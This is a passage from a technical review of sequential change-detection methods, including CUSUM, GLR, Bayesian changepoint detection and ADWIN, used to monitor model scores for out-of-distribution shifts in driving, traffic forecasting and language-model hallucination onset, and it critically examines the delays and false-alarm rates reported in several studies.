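Guessing half the true shift keeps 75 per cent of the rate. Guessing twice the true shift leaves no upward trend, so the alarm depends on a chance run of high scores. The table gives mean delays, in observations, at γ = 720,000, using the same approximation as before.

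| CUSUM built for | True shift 0.5 | True shift 1 | True shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | 83 | 30 | 13 |
| d = 1 | 164 | 24 | 8 |
| d = 2 | 2,400 | 50 | 7 |

Designing the test for the smallest shift adds six frames of delay when the true shift is 1 or 2, whereas designing it for the largest raises the delay for the smallest shift from 4 seconds to 2 minutes. A low d is also safer when rain thickens gradually, because S starts trending upward only once the mean passes d/2. If the mean rises by 0.01 per frame and noise is ignored, S reaches the threshold after about 91 frames for d = 0.5, 98 for d = 1 and 134 for d = 2.

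Guo and Su apply the same principle to forecasting errors. If they know only the mean and variance of the errors after the change, they use a Gaussian density with those values for g. This works as long as S drifts downwards before the change and upwards after it. If they know nothing about g, they use f shifted upwards by κ, the smallest shift the user wants to detect. They set κ = 1 in their experiments. Either way, each new error takes only one update.

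More general robust versions use the pair of densities, one possible before the change and one possible after it, that is hardest to tell apart. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes a CUSUM that uses this least favourable pair as f and g, if such a pair exists. Das and Ganguly (2026), in *OT-DETECT*, derive the pair from recorded sensor errors, some from normal operation and some from attacks. They allow each distribution to differ from its recorded sample by up to a chosen distance, and find the hardest pair by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The problem has n² + 3n variables for n recorded errors, or 251,500 for 500 errors, but the designer solves it before deployment. The method needs recordings of attacks, although they describe it as making no assumptions about the attack, so its robustness covers only attacks that resemble the recorded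 ones.

A similar formula covers scores that are not likelihood ratios. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, considers a CUSUM that adds an arbitrary quantity Y for each observation, with a negative mean before the change and a positive mean after it. Let ω be the positive number for which the mean of $e^{\omega Y}$ before the change is exactly 1. For large γ and independent observations, the delay is then approximately

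$$\frac{\log\gamma}{\omega\,\mathbb{E}_g[Y]}.$$

The denominator never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the two are equal only if the underlying score is the log-likelihood ratio, possibly rescaled or shifted by a constant. Rescaling a poor score can't shorten the delay. For example, doubling every Y halves ω and leaves the delay unchanged.

### Estimating the change while looking for it

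The generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLR, estimates the shift from the data. For every possible start it finds the shift that fits the later scores best, and then it takes the largest resulting sum. For a Gaussian mean with known variance, the best-fitting shift is the average of the scores since the start. The sum for the last n scores then becomes

$$\frac{n\bar{x}^2}{2} = \frac{Z^2}{2},$$

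where Z is the standardised mean of a window of n scores. In this case, GLR is equivalent to running moving averages of every length at once with the same threshold on the size of Z.

For the ten invented scores, the best start is again observation 5. The estimated shift is 1.25, and the GLR statistic is 4.7, compared with 4.5 for CUSUM. Fitting the shift raises the statistic on in-distribution data too, so GLR needs a higher threshold for the same run length.

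GLR also requires more computation. CUSUM stores one number, but GLR has to check every possible start again at each new observation. After an hour of driving at 20 frames a second, that is 72,000 starts per frame.

Lai proposed considering only change points within the last w observations. To keep first-order optimality, the window must be at least as long as CUSUM's delay, so w must exceed log γ / I. *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (2022) explains, for a similar test, that the change has to be detected while its start is still inside the window. At γ = 720,000, the minimum window is 27 observations for a shift of 1, 108 for 0.5 and 432 for 0.25.

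The designer therefore still needs to name the smallest shift worth detecting, but a window that is too long does much less harm here than in a moving average. The test can use a recent starting point within the window, so old scores do not dilute a large new shift. A window that is too short delays detection. When Xie and colleagues simulated a Gaussian shift of 1, the delay was clearly longer with a window of 10 than with a window of 30. Ten observations after the shift provide evidence of 5 on average, which is less than the 6.9 needed to reach a threshold of log 1,000.

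Lai also used a different false-alarm requirement, that the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of m observations be at most α, where m is also the window length. A threshold of log(2m/α) meets this requirement. For a window of 200 frames and α = 0.001, the threshold is 12.9, and the chance of a false alarm in any ten seconds is at most 0.1 per cent. The window must then satisfy m ≥ |log α|/I, which 200 frames do for shifts of about 0.26 or more.

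The same threshold works for Lai's mixture version, which averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible shifts instead of using the best-fitting one. This average is also a likelihood ratio, so the guarantee needs no further correction for the unknown shift.

Limiting the window can also help to identify what has changed. Suppose a detector keeps one sum for fog and another for a dirty lens, each counted from the start time that makes it largest. In some settings, the sum for the wrong cause can grow for a while after the change and exceed the sum for the right one. *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* finds that this period is longer when the change comes later, and that considering only recent start times reduces the problem.

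### A short window for the estimate and a long sum for the evidence

A window-limited GLR needs a window with enough data both to estimate the shift and to show that it happened. Xie and colleagues separate the two tasks. Their detector estimates the shift from the last w observations, uses that estimate in the CUSUM update for the next observation, and accumulates the evidence in a running sum. Because the estimate never uses the observation being judged, a threshold of log γ still guarantees an average run length of at least γ.

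Estimation error slows the rise of S. For a Gaussian mean, the average gain per observation falls from δ²/2 to

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2w}.$$

For a shift of 0.5, a window of 4 leaves no gain, while a window of 21 keeps 81 per cent of it. A longer window gives a better estimate but takes longer to fill with changed data. According to their formula, the best length for a shift of δ is about √(2 log γ)/δ². At γ = 720,000, that is about 5 observations for a shift of 1 and 21 for a shift of 0.5, compared with 27 and 108 for the window-limited GLR.

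They compared the methods in simulations with 1,000 runs each. For a shift of 1, the window-limited GLR had a shorter delay than their method. For a shift of 0.5 it was no better, and for a shift of 0.3 it was clearly worse.

The same simulations included a CUSUM built for the smallest shift the designer wanted to detect. When that smallest shift was 0.1 and the true shift was 0.3, the CUSUM performed worse than their method. The Gaussian formula predicts this, because a guess of one third of the true shift keeps only 56 per cent of the best rate. Their method also needs a smallest shift, because its proofs exclude changes too small to distinguish from no change.

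### Several windows at once

The best estimation window still depends on the unknown shift, so Xie and colleagues also run one detector for every window length from 1 to W and raise an alarm as soon as any of them reaches a common threshold. More detectors mean more chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall average time between false alarms at least γ, they raise the threshold from log γ to log(Wγ), which in effect requires each detector to average W times as long between false alarms.

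Running 15 windows in parallel raises the threshold at γ = 720,000 from 13.5 to 16.2. For a shift of 1, this adds 5.4 observations to the leading term of the delay. The actual added delay is probably smaller, because the detectors share much of their data and their false alarms tend to coincide. In the simulations, 15 parallel windows performed almost as well as the single best window, which the designer would have to know in advance. The parallel version can also start after one observation, without waiting for a long window to fill.

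Moving averages can share a false-alarm budget in the same way. Dividing a per-look rate of 0.001 equally among three windows raises each threshold from z = 3.09 to 3.40. For shifts of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the expected mean then reaches the threshold when shifted observations fill windows of 12, 47 and 186 observations, respectively. A detector with only one window would need just 10, 39 or 153 observations, but its window would suit only one of the three shifts. Covering a fourfold range of shifts therefore makes each window about a fifth longer.

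The table compares the costs. The example lengths are for γ = 720,000 and a smallest shift of 0.5.

| Test | Data stored | Work per new observation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | w scores | Constant |
| CUSUM | One number | Constant |
| GLR with all starts | Grows with the stream | Grows with the stream |
| Window-limited GLR | w scores, at least 108 | Up to order w² |
| CUSUM with estimated shift | w scores, about 21, and one sum | Order w |
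| Parallel CUSUMs with estimated shifts | W scores and W sums | Order W |

The work grows as w² because the window-limited GLR applies a separate estimate to all the scores after each start. With 108 starts, that is about 5,900 terms per frame. For a Gaussian mean, running totals reduce the work to order w. Even 5,900 additions take far less time than the two or three milliseconds a neural network takes to score a frame, so the difference hardly matters for a single camera, but it does when a system monitors thousands of sensors or when each estimate requires its own iterative fit.

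### When a fixed window still does better

CUSUM's optimality applies to the average delay in detecting lasting changes. A shift of 1 that lasts only ten frames adds 5 to S on average, whereas an average run length of ten hours needs a threshold of about 11.6. In Noonan's simulations, a moving sum did better than CUSUM when the window length matched the length of the event. CUSUM can raise false alarms from runs of any length, including lengths the event never has. A fixed window risks them at only one length, so it can use its whole false-alarm budget there. A fixed window is likewise better suited when an alarm counts only within a set number of observations, as in the criterion of Tajer and Heydari, and the window has that length.

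Short events are hard for any method to detect, as a study of text from language models shows. Itkin tried to detect the first token (a word or part of a word) of invented claims, which lasted about 11 tokens on average. With an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, every detector caught less than a third of the claims. The fastest took 11 to 13 tokens for those it caught, about the length of an average claim, and 56 to 66 tokens counting the misses. The study did not test a moving average of matched length, so it shows only that accumulating evidence does not help enough when the event ends too soon.

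A fixed window also recovers faster when a change ends. After one minute of heavy rain at δ = 1, an uncapped S has grown to about 600, and it takes another minute of clear frames to return to zero. A moving average over 40 frames contains no wet frames two seconds after the rain stops. To make CUSUM signal the end of the rain as well as its start, a designer has to reset the sum after an alarm or cap it.

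Detecting events defined by the order of frames also requires a window, because a CUSUM on single-frame scores responds to a frozen camera only if the repeated frame happens to score high enough. If the frozen frame scores 0.2, each copy contributes −0.3 and S stays at zero. If it scores 0.6, each copy adds 0.1, and S reaches a threshold of 11.6 after 116 frames.

Conditional densities would solve this in principle, because an exact copy of the previous frame is extremely unlikely during ordinary driving. But they would require a probability model of how each camera image follows from the last, which is hard to build. CODiT avoids such a model by scoring 16-frame windows, and a CUSUM can accumulate those scores. The window captures the order of frames, while the running sum sets how long evidence builds up before an alarm. Because the windows overlap, the designer still has to set the threshold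 from recorded driving.

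## Change detection on the scores of learned models

CUSUM needs the densities of the scores before and after the change. A neural network provides neither density, so the designer has to estimate how normal scores are distributed, how each score depends on earlier ones, and what OOD scores will look like. Recordings of normal operation can supply the first two. OOD scores are harder to describe in advance, because there may be no recordings of the failures that matter most.

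Scores on normal data often cluster around several typical values, or modes. A network that forecasts traffic makes small errors on a quiet motorway and large ones at a crowded junction, even if its training data cover both. A single density fitted to the pooled errors misrepresents the errors at each place.

Some methods store examples instead of fitting densities. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) describes a CUSUM that compares each new observation with a database of normal ones. This avoids assuming a particular density, but the quality of the stored examples still limits the detector.

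### Two error modes in traffic forecasts

Guo and Su's 2025 monitor, Mode-Aware CUSUM, uses a network's forecasting errors as its scores. They studied these errors for two networks, GRIP++ and FQA. On three traffic datasets, the logarithm of the average error over the forecast period formed two clusters, which a mixture of two Gaussians fitted well. On NGSIM, which records motorway traffic, the high-error cluster contained 5.9 per cent of the errors for GRIP++ but 19.2 per cent for FQA. The designer must therefore re-estimate the distribution of errors under normal conditions whenever the network changes.

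The number of road users, their speeds and the appearance of the scene did not reliably indicate the current mode, so the monitor infers it from the newest error ε. It chooses the mode *m* with the larger value of $\pi_m f_m(\varepsilon)$, where $\pi_m$ is the mode's share of normal errors and $f_m$ its density. It keeps a separate CUSUM for each mode and updates only the one for the inferred mode.

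An invented example shows why one density for all traffic can fail. Suppose normal errors average 0 in the low mode, which covers 90 per cent of driving, and 3 in the high mode. OOD errors average 4, and all three distributions have a standard deviation of 1. During a long stretch of ordinary high-error traffic, a CUSUM based on the whole mixture gains about 1.3 per frame, because errors near 3 have a low density under the mixture. It passes a threshold of ln 72,000, or 11.2, after about nine frames. In the same traffic, a CUSUM based on the high mode's own density loses 0.5 per frame.

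Inferring the mode from the same error weakens this protection. In the example, errors above 2.23 count as high. The lowest 22 per cent of errors in high-error traffic therefore go to the other CUSUM, and the rest average 3.38 instead of 3, so the high-mode CUSUM falls by an average of only 0.12 per update. A threshold of 11.2 guarantees an average run length of 72,000 updates if the mode is known. If the mode is inferred this way, the guarantee drops to about 80 updates, although the true average would be longer. These wrong assignments all push the high-mode CUSUM towards an alarm, whereas Guo and Su's argument that later evidence makes up for a wrong assignment is about a single one.

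The monitor also adapts its threshold, starting from

$$h_m = \frac{2}{d_m^2}\ln\frac{1-\beta_m}{\alpha_m}, \qquad d_m = r_m\hat\sigma_m,$$

where $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are the target rates of false alarms and misses, $\hat\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the last 50 errors in that mode, and $r_m$ is a tuning constant. A moving average then smooths the result. The logarithm is the evidence that a classical sequential test requires, and $d_m^2/2$ stands for the evidence per observation. Their ratio is a number of observations, yet the monitor compares it with accumulated evidence. The threshold also depends on the units of the error, since doubling $\hat\sigma_m$ divides it by four. The target $\alpha_m$ therefore guarantees nothing by itself, and the designer has to measure the false-alarm rate on recorded traffic. For formal guarantees, Guo and Su refer to their 2026 paper, but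 its theorems cover a different detector.

They tested three levels of knowledge about the OOD errors.

| Knowledge of OOD errors | Density used for them | Delay, steps | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The true density | 8.2 | 0.034 |
| Mean and variance only | A Gaussian | 9.1 | 0.036 |
| None | The normal density shifted by 1 | 12.4 | 0.035 |

The delay is about 50% longer without any information about the OOD errors. Guo and Su define the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of the mean time to a false alarm, so all three versions raise a false alarm about every 28 steps, which is far too often for a car.

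Another experiment compared the monitor with a single-distribution CUSUM on synthetic sequences of 3,000 steps, with 5,000 runs for each pattern of mode switching.

| How the mode changes | Delay, one distribution | Delay, mode-aware | Mean time to false alarm, one distribution | Mean time to false alarm, mode-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Independently at each step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
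| Arbitrary pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Markov chain | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

The mode-aware version had shorter delays and fewer false alarms in every case. The gains were large under the arbitrary pattern and the Markov chain, in which the next mode depends on the present one. The gain under independent switching is suspicious because the errors there are independent draws from the mixture. For such errors, Moustakides's theorem shows that no detector can have a smaller worst-case delay than a correctly specified single-distribution CUSUM with the same average run length. Either the baseline used the wrong density or the experiment did not measure worst-case delay.

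### Modelling how errors follow one another

In their 2026 follow-up paper, Guo and Su no longer assume that the designer can specify the OOD errors in advance, whether by a density or by a minimum shift. They also model the dependence between normal errors with a hidden Markov model, in which the mode follows a Markov chain and the detector observes only the errors. The fitted probability of switching modes at each step ranged from 0.15 for cars following one another on a motorway to 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians.

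The detector examines pairs of consecutive errors to capture this dependence. Suppose traffic is in each mode half the time. If each mode lasts 100 steps, nearly every pair contains two high or two low errors. If the mode switches at every step, every pair contains one of each. Single errors have the same distribution in both cases, so a detector that ignores their order cannot distinguish the two cases.

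The detector, called DC-MMD, collects pairs from separate blocks of 50 errors and measures how far each block is from normal data. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel *k*, a function that gives two pairs a similarity between 0 and 1. With X and X′ for pairs from the block, and Y and Y′ for pairs from the normal reference, the squared distance is

$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)].$$

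The distance is zero if the two distributions match. The detector subtracts a fixed offset ζ from each block's distance and accumulates the results in a CUSUM.

Guo and Su created OOD data by shifting recorded trajectories about half a metre on average, which raised the mean forecasting error by 148 per cent. At the same false-alarm level, the detection delay was 17.5 steps for DC-MMD, 26.9 for Mode-Aware CUSUM and 41.4 for a CUSUM with one Gaussian. When the simulated errors had heavier tails, the delay grew by at most 18 per cent for DC-MMD, compared with 52 per cent for the Gaussian CUSUM.

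DC-MMD makes no assumptions about the shift, but it did not detect the change faster than a simple robust alternative. With an unknown OOD distribution, DC-MMD took 16.7 steps and a CUSUM built for a minimum shift of 2 took 16.4. Guo and Su plausibly expect the CUSUM to do worse if the assumed shift is wrong, but this comparison did not test that.

The delays are hard to interpret. A worst-case delay of 17.5 steps is impossible with separate blocks of 50, because a change at the start of a block cannot cause an alarm until 49 steps later. Guo and Su also mention sliding-window updates when they discuss computing cost. If the experiments used sliding windows, the theorems for separate blocks do not directly apply.

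The matched false-alarm level is also unclear because the paper gives the mean time to false alarm as "≈ 2" without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in the 2025 paper, it means 100 steps. The test with an unknown OOD distribution used "≈ 1", which would then mean a false alarm every 10 steps on average, less time than the detector takes to raise an alarm after a real change. The results support a ranking of the detectors within this study, but not a forecast of how soon a car would get a warning.

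In *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) proved that their method's average run length grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while its worst-case delay grows at most linearly. The method therefore has the same logarithmic relation between delay and run length as CUSUM, although its constants may be much larger. For the proof to hold, the influence of the process's starting state must fade quickly, and the offset must be large enough to cover estimation error. They tested the method on faults in electrical microgrids and solar-power systems.

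### Bayesian change detection with a constant hazard

CUSUM treats the change point as unknown and is designed for the worst case, while Bayesian methods treat it as random and assign it probabilities in advance. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which led to the two monitors above, describes the best Bayesian rule, the Shiryaev test. The test raises an alarm when the probability that the change has already happened exceeds a threshold.

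The probability that a change occurs at the next step is called the hazard, H. If H is constant and the designer knows the densities f and g, the odds that the change has happened are updated by

$$\Lambda_t = \frac{\Lambda_{t-1} + H}{1-H}\cdot\frac{g(x_t)}{f(x_t)}.$$

For small H, these odds are about H times the total fortune in the e-detector that starts a new gambler at every look. If one change is expected per hour at 20 frames a second, H is 1/72,000, and an alarm at even odds is equivalent to an e-detector threshold of 72,000. Raising H tenfold has the same effect as dividing that threshold by ten.

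Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, extended this idea to repeated changes with unknown new parameters. Fearnhead and Liu derived the same calculation independently, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013). The method tracks the probability of every possible run length, here meaning the time since the last change rather than the time to a false alarm. Before each new score, it moves a share H of the probability to a new run starting at that score. It then multiplies each run's probability by how well the data from that run predicted the score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

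Suppose a long stretch of scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The designer assumes that the mean of any new stretch follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The next two scores are 3.0 and 3.2. With a hazard of 1 in 100, the probability of a recent change rises to 13 per cent after the first score and 95 per cent after the second. With a hazard of 1 in 10,000, the probability is only 15 per cent after both scores.

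Adams and MacKay applied the method to measurements from a drilled well, share prices and the dates of coal-mining disasters. They set the average time between changes to 250 observations for the well and the share prices and 1,000 weeks for the disasters. The computation grows with the length of the stream unless the method drops very unlikely run lengths. The method also assumes that observations between changes are independent.

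### A hazard that varies with context

A constant hazard makes a change equally likely at every frame. In *STREAM-OOD*, Khalili, Bardey and Smyth (2026) instead used a small neural network to set the hazard at each step. They monitored traffic cameras using a novelty score, standardised by its mean and standard deviation under normal conditions. The network's inputs are the latest standardised score, its change since the previous frame, a moving average, and a signal that controls whether the system updates its model of normal frames. They trained the network on labelled examples of when conditions had changed.

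The data consist of 1,440 hours of video from 30 junctions in New York City, including 679 OOD events that lasted from three minutes to more than 12 hours. The events include rain, snow, construction work, artificial lens obstructions and camera tilts.

| Rule on the standardised score | Delay, frames | False alarms per hour | Alerts per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Constant hazard of 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
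| Tuned constant hazard | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The learned hazard has both the shortest delay and the fewest false alarms, so although the false-alarm rates are not matched, its advantage does not depend on the chosen threshold. It also worked on ten new junctions after training on 20 others, with a delay of 3.2 frames and 1.7 false alarms an hour. But at 1.6 false alarms an hour per camera, the network of 30 cameras would produce about 48 an hour.

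The constant hazard of 0.01 is a weak baseline because it implies a change every 100 frames, whereas the events start or end about once an hour on average. The scoring rules also favour early alerts, because an alert that begins before an event and continues into it counts as a detection with no delay rather than a false alarm.

The learned hazard invalidates the Bayesian calculation because the newest score counts twice, first in the hazard network and again as evidence in the update. A reported change probability of 99 per cent therefore need not mean that 99 in 100 such alarms are correct. The study gives a lower bound on delay of the same form as Lorden's, but no upper bound on its own detector's delay or false alarms.

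### The first token of an invented claim

For language models, Itkin measures delay in tokens from the start of an invented claim. He used 2,700 generated texts from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked unsupported claims. Of these texts, 943 contain at least one marked claim. Each token has 33 features, including the probability that the model gave it and a measure of whether the source text supports it. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, turns these features into the log-odds that the token belongs to an invented claim.

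The detector subtracts a constant from each token's log-odds, set halfway between the averages for faithful and invented tokens, and accumulates the differences in a CUSUM. Training a network to classify tokens can in theory recover the exact log-likelihood ratio without estimating each density separately. At an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, the learned CUSUM took 11.5 tokens to detect the claims it caught, compared with about 41 for a CUSUM that used fitted Gaussian densities.

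Itkin compared the learned CUSUM with Lorden's leading term. He estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the features of invented and faithful tokens at 3.5, which gives

$$\frac{\ln 100}{3.5} \approx 1.3 \text{ tokens}.$$

The learned score provides only 0.78 units of usable evidence per token, so the same formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. The weaker score therefore lengthens the predicted delay by a factor of 4.5, but the measured delay is still about twice the prediction.

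The 1.3-token figure is a reference point rather than a strict minimum, because the run length is only 100 tokens and a typical claim lasts only 11. Itkin's estimate also assumes that the evidence from each token is independent, although some features cover several tokens. A different estimator gave a divergence of 2.8, which raises the figure to 1.6 tokens.

### How estimation errors become evidence

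A cumulative test adds up any error in the estimated distribution of normal scores, because the error affects every observation. If the designer estimates the mean normal score slightly too low, each normal score adds a little false evidence of a change. The following table shows the approximate mean time to false alarm for two CUSUMs designed for ten hours at 20 frames a second, with the error measured in standard deviations.

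| True mean minus estimated mean | CUSUM built for a shift of 1 | CUSUM built for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 0.1 | 1.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 0.2 | 10 minutes | 65 seconds |
| 0.3 | 100 seconds | 14 seconds |

A CUSUM built for a small shift is less likely to miss weak changes, but it is more sensitive to estimation error. Underestimating the spread also makes false alarms more frequent. If the true standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than estimated, the CUSUM built for a shift of 1 raises a false alarm every 1.4 hours instead of every ten hours.

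If scores are independent, the mean of 400 normal scores is within 0.1 standard deviations of the true mean about 95 per cent of the time. If the scores of neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, the same accuracy requires about 7,600 frames, or just over six minutes of video. That much video is easy to collect for one kind of road, but scores from motorway driving are a poor guide to normal scores in a crowded city.

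In DC-MMD, for example, Guo and Su set the offset to 0.05, the average distance they measured for normal blocks. Subtracting the average leaves the sum with no trend, although they say it gives the sum a downward one. The sum then wanders upwards by chance, and doubling the threshold makes false alarms only about four times rarer, whereas under the theorem the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold.

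The false-alarm proof by Zhang and colleagues requires a much larger offset, above 0.4 for blocks of 50 errors. With an offset of 0.05, the proof would need blocks of more than 3,200 errors, or more than 800 if the normal reference were exact. Guo and Su treat their reference as exact in the delay proof, although they estimated it from training data. Zhang and colleagues compare each block with a fresh block of normal data, whereas with a fixed reference the same error affects every comparison.

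Dependence between scores can be just as damaging as a wrong mean. Itkin found a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring learned scores on faithful text. Raising the threshold by 10 would make false alarms about 13,000 times rarer if the scores were independent, but only about 1.6 times rarer at the rate he measured from actual alarms.

The published robustness tests mostly do not cover this weakness. In 2025, Guo and Su changed the assumed spread of the OOD errors by 50 per cent and found that the false-alarm rate stayed stable, as expected, because false alarms depend mainly on the normal distribution. Their 2026 test with heavier tails compared delays at a matched false-alarm level, so it does not show how many false alarms a threshold set on the wrong distribution would produce. A more useful test would set the threshold on some roads and count false alarms on others. Khalili and colleagues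 came closest to this by testing on ten new junctions, but they describe it as a test of the hazard network and do not say whether the normal mean and standard deviation also came from other junctions.

### Better scores and better stopping rules

A new detector can give earlier alarms because its score separates OOD data better or because its stopping rule uses the score better. Telling these effects apart requires changing the score and the stopping rule one at a time. Itkin did this at an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens. The table gives the mean delay in tokens for the claims each version detected.

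| Source of the score | Alarm on the latest score | CUSUM on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.8 | about 26 |
| Boosted decision trees | 17.9 | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 | 11.5 |

Replacing logistic regression with decision trees shortened the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, while adding a CUSUM to either shortened it by about 4.5. The recurrent network gained less from a CUSUM because its score already draws on earlier tokens. The recurrent network's advantage over decision trees with a CUSUM could be due to chance.

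These delays exclude missed claims. The recurrent network with a CUSUM caught 24 per cent of claims, compared with 40 per cent for decision trees without a CUSUM, so it may look faster partly because it missed the claims that take longest to detect. The table therefore probably overstates the benefit of accumulation.

Khalili and colleagues used the same standardised score for all four rules, so the differences between them do not come from a better score. But only the learned hazard was trained on labelled changes, and a CUSUM combined with a classifier trained on the same labels might have done as well. In Mode-Aware CUSUM, Guo and Su changed both the densities and the threshold, so we cannot tell from their comparison which change shortened the delay.

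Itkin's measurements and first-order formula suggest that a perfect rule for accumulating the existing log-odds would cut the delay by only about a tenth, whereas a score that captured all the information in the features would cut it to about a quarter of its present length. That information is hard to use because most of the difference between faithful and invented tokens lies in the spread of the features, while a CUSUM on the log-odds responds mainly to their averages. Itkin also added a feature based on whether repeated answers from the model contradicted one another. It raised the estimated divergence by 0.83, but the retrained detector was no faster.

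## Windows that lengthen and shorten with the data

Collecting more normal scores reduces estimation error, but old scores may reflect conditions that no longer hold. A fixed window's length is a compromise chosen in advance. The adaptive windows described here change length during operation, based on the data rather than on the time left before harm.

### Reference windows and test windows

A detector that compares recent scores with earlier ones uses two windows. The reference window describes normal data, and the test window describes recent data. If scores are independent with standard deviation 1, the means of a reference window of $n_0$ scores and a test window of $n_1$ scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of

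$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}}.$$

With 20 scores in each window and α = 0.001, the window means must differ by 0.98 to raise an alarm. Lengthening the reference window to 200 scores lowers this threshold to 0.72, but lengthening it to 2,000 lowers the threshold only to 0.69, because most of the remaining noise comes from the test window. With 200 scores in the reference window, lengthening the test window to 80 lowers the threshold to 0.41, but a sudden shift of 1 then takes 33 samples to reach the threshold instead of 15.

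A longer reference window does not add this delay, but its oldest scores may come from another road or season. Sliding it along directly behind the test window can keep it up to date, but changed data then pass into it. If both windows hold *w* samples, the difference between their means grows for *w* samples after a sudden change, then shrinks, and disappears after 2*w*. The detector misses the change if it does not raise the alarm within that time.

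### How ADWIN chooses where to cut

Bifet and Gavaldà's ADWIN (adaptive windowing, 2007) doesn't fix the length of the reference or test window in advance. It keeps one window of recent observations and, after each new observation, considers the possible ways to cut that window into an older reference window and a newer test window. If their means differ by more than a bound ε at any cut, ADWIN signals a change and discards its oldest observations until the difference is within the bound at every cut. Otherwise the window keeps growing. Like parallel windows, ADWIN tests many lengths at once.

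Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the bound as

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{n_0 n_1}{n_0 + n_1},$$

where |W| is the length of the whole window and δ is a confidence parameter (not the size of the shift, as elsewhere). They call *m* the harmonic mean of the two lengths, but the guarantee requires half the usual harmonic mean, which is the *m* shown here.

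The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages of independent observations between 0 and 1 can stray by chance. The factor |W| corrects for testing many possible cuts. When nothing has changed, the chance that any cut exceeds the bound at a given check is below δ. At 20 checks a second, δ = 0.01 would permit false alarms at up to 720 checks an hour on average. The actual number is usually far lower because the inequality allows for the most variable scores possible, but correlated frames can raise it.

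Suppose δ is 0.01 and the window holds 100 clear frames that each score 0.2. A downpour then starts, and every new frame scores 1.0. The means on either side of the change differ by 0.8. After nine wet frames, *m* is 8.26 and ε is 0.804, so ADWIN keeps the whole window. After the tenth, ε falls to 0.767 and ADWIN signals a change. It discards 69 clear frames at once, and by the twentieth wet frame only 11 clear frames are left.

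A long history helps most when the change is small. If wet frames score 0.5 instead of 1.0, ADWIN needs 183 of them after 100 clear frames but only 78 after 1,000. For the downpour, the longer history adds one frame to the delay, because ε must also allow for more possible cuts.

Storing every observation and testing every cut would be slow, so ADWIN compresses the window. It groups observations into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the largest blocks holding the oldest data, and stores only the total and count for each block. When there are too many blocks of one size, it merges the two oldest into a block of twice the size. With at most five blocks of each size, an hour of video at 20 frames a second fits into no more than 70 blocks. ADWIN tests only the cuts between blocks, so it locates recent changes more precisely than old ones.

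Khan and Sadaoui apply ADWIN to a classifier's errors, which requires true labels. The same test works without labels on OOD scores scaled between 0 and 1. The test compares only means, so it misses a change that affects only the spread or order of the scores.

Their evaluation covers 15 methods for handling drift, a change in a stream's distribution. It measures the AUROC of a classifier that retrains on recent data after each alarm, but it doesn't report detection delays or false-alarm rates, so it gives little guidance on windows. With a decision-tree classifier, the six window-based detectors all had an average AUROC of 0.60 or 0.61 on abrupt changes and 0.59 or 0.60 on gradual ones.

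On four of the six synthetic streams, these classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. An adaptive random forest, which replaces individual trees as they become outdated, scored at least 0.96 on the same four, so those streams were learnable. Khan and Sadaoui used a window of 50 throughout, and retraining on so few examples may have limited the classifiers more than the choice of detector did.

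### Resizing a window by the variety of the data

*Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces* (Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues, 2020) measures both accuracy and delay. The data are records of office work, such as the steps a bank takes to assess a loan application. Each completed case leaves a trace, the ordered list of its steps. The method first converts traces into "runs", which ignore the order of steps that can happen in parallel, so that harmless reordering does not look like a change.

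Two adjacent windows of equal length slide forward with each new run. A chi-square test compares how often each kind of run occurs in the two windows. The detector signals a change when the p-value stays below 0.05 for a set number of consecutive tests, usually a third of the window length.

The resizing rule depends on variety:

$$\text{next size} = \text{current size} \times \frac{\text{distinct runs in the new windows}}{\text{distinct runs in the previous windows}}.$$

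If the number of distinct runs rises from 10 to 11, a window of 50 grows to 55, because each kind of run must occur often enough for the test to be reliable. When there are fewer distinct runs, a shorter window is enough.

Maaradji and colleagues simulated a loan process with 18 types of change and placed nine sudden changes in each record. They measured accuracy by the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of changes detected). With a fixed window of 25 traces, the F-score was 0.45 and the mean delay was 110 traces. Letting the window adapt from that starting size raised the F-score to 0.85 and cut the mean delay to 28 traces.

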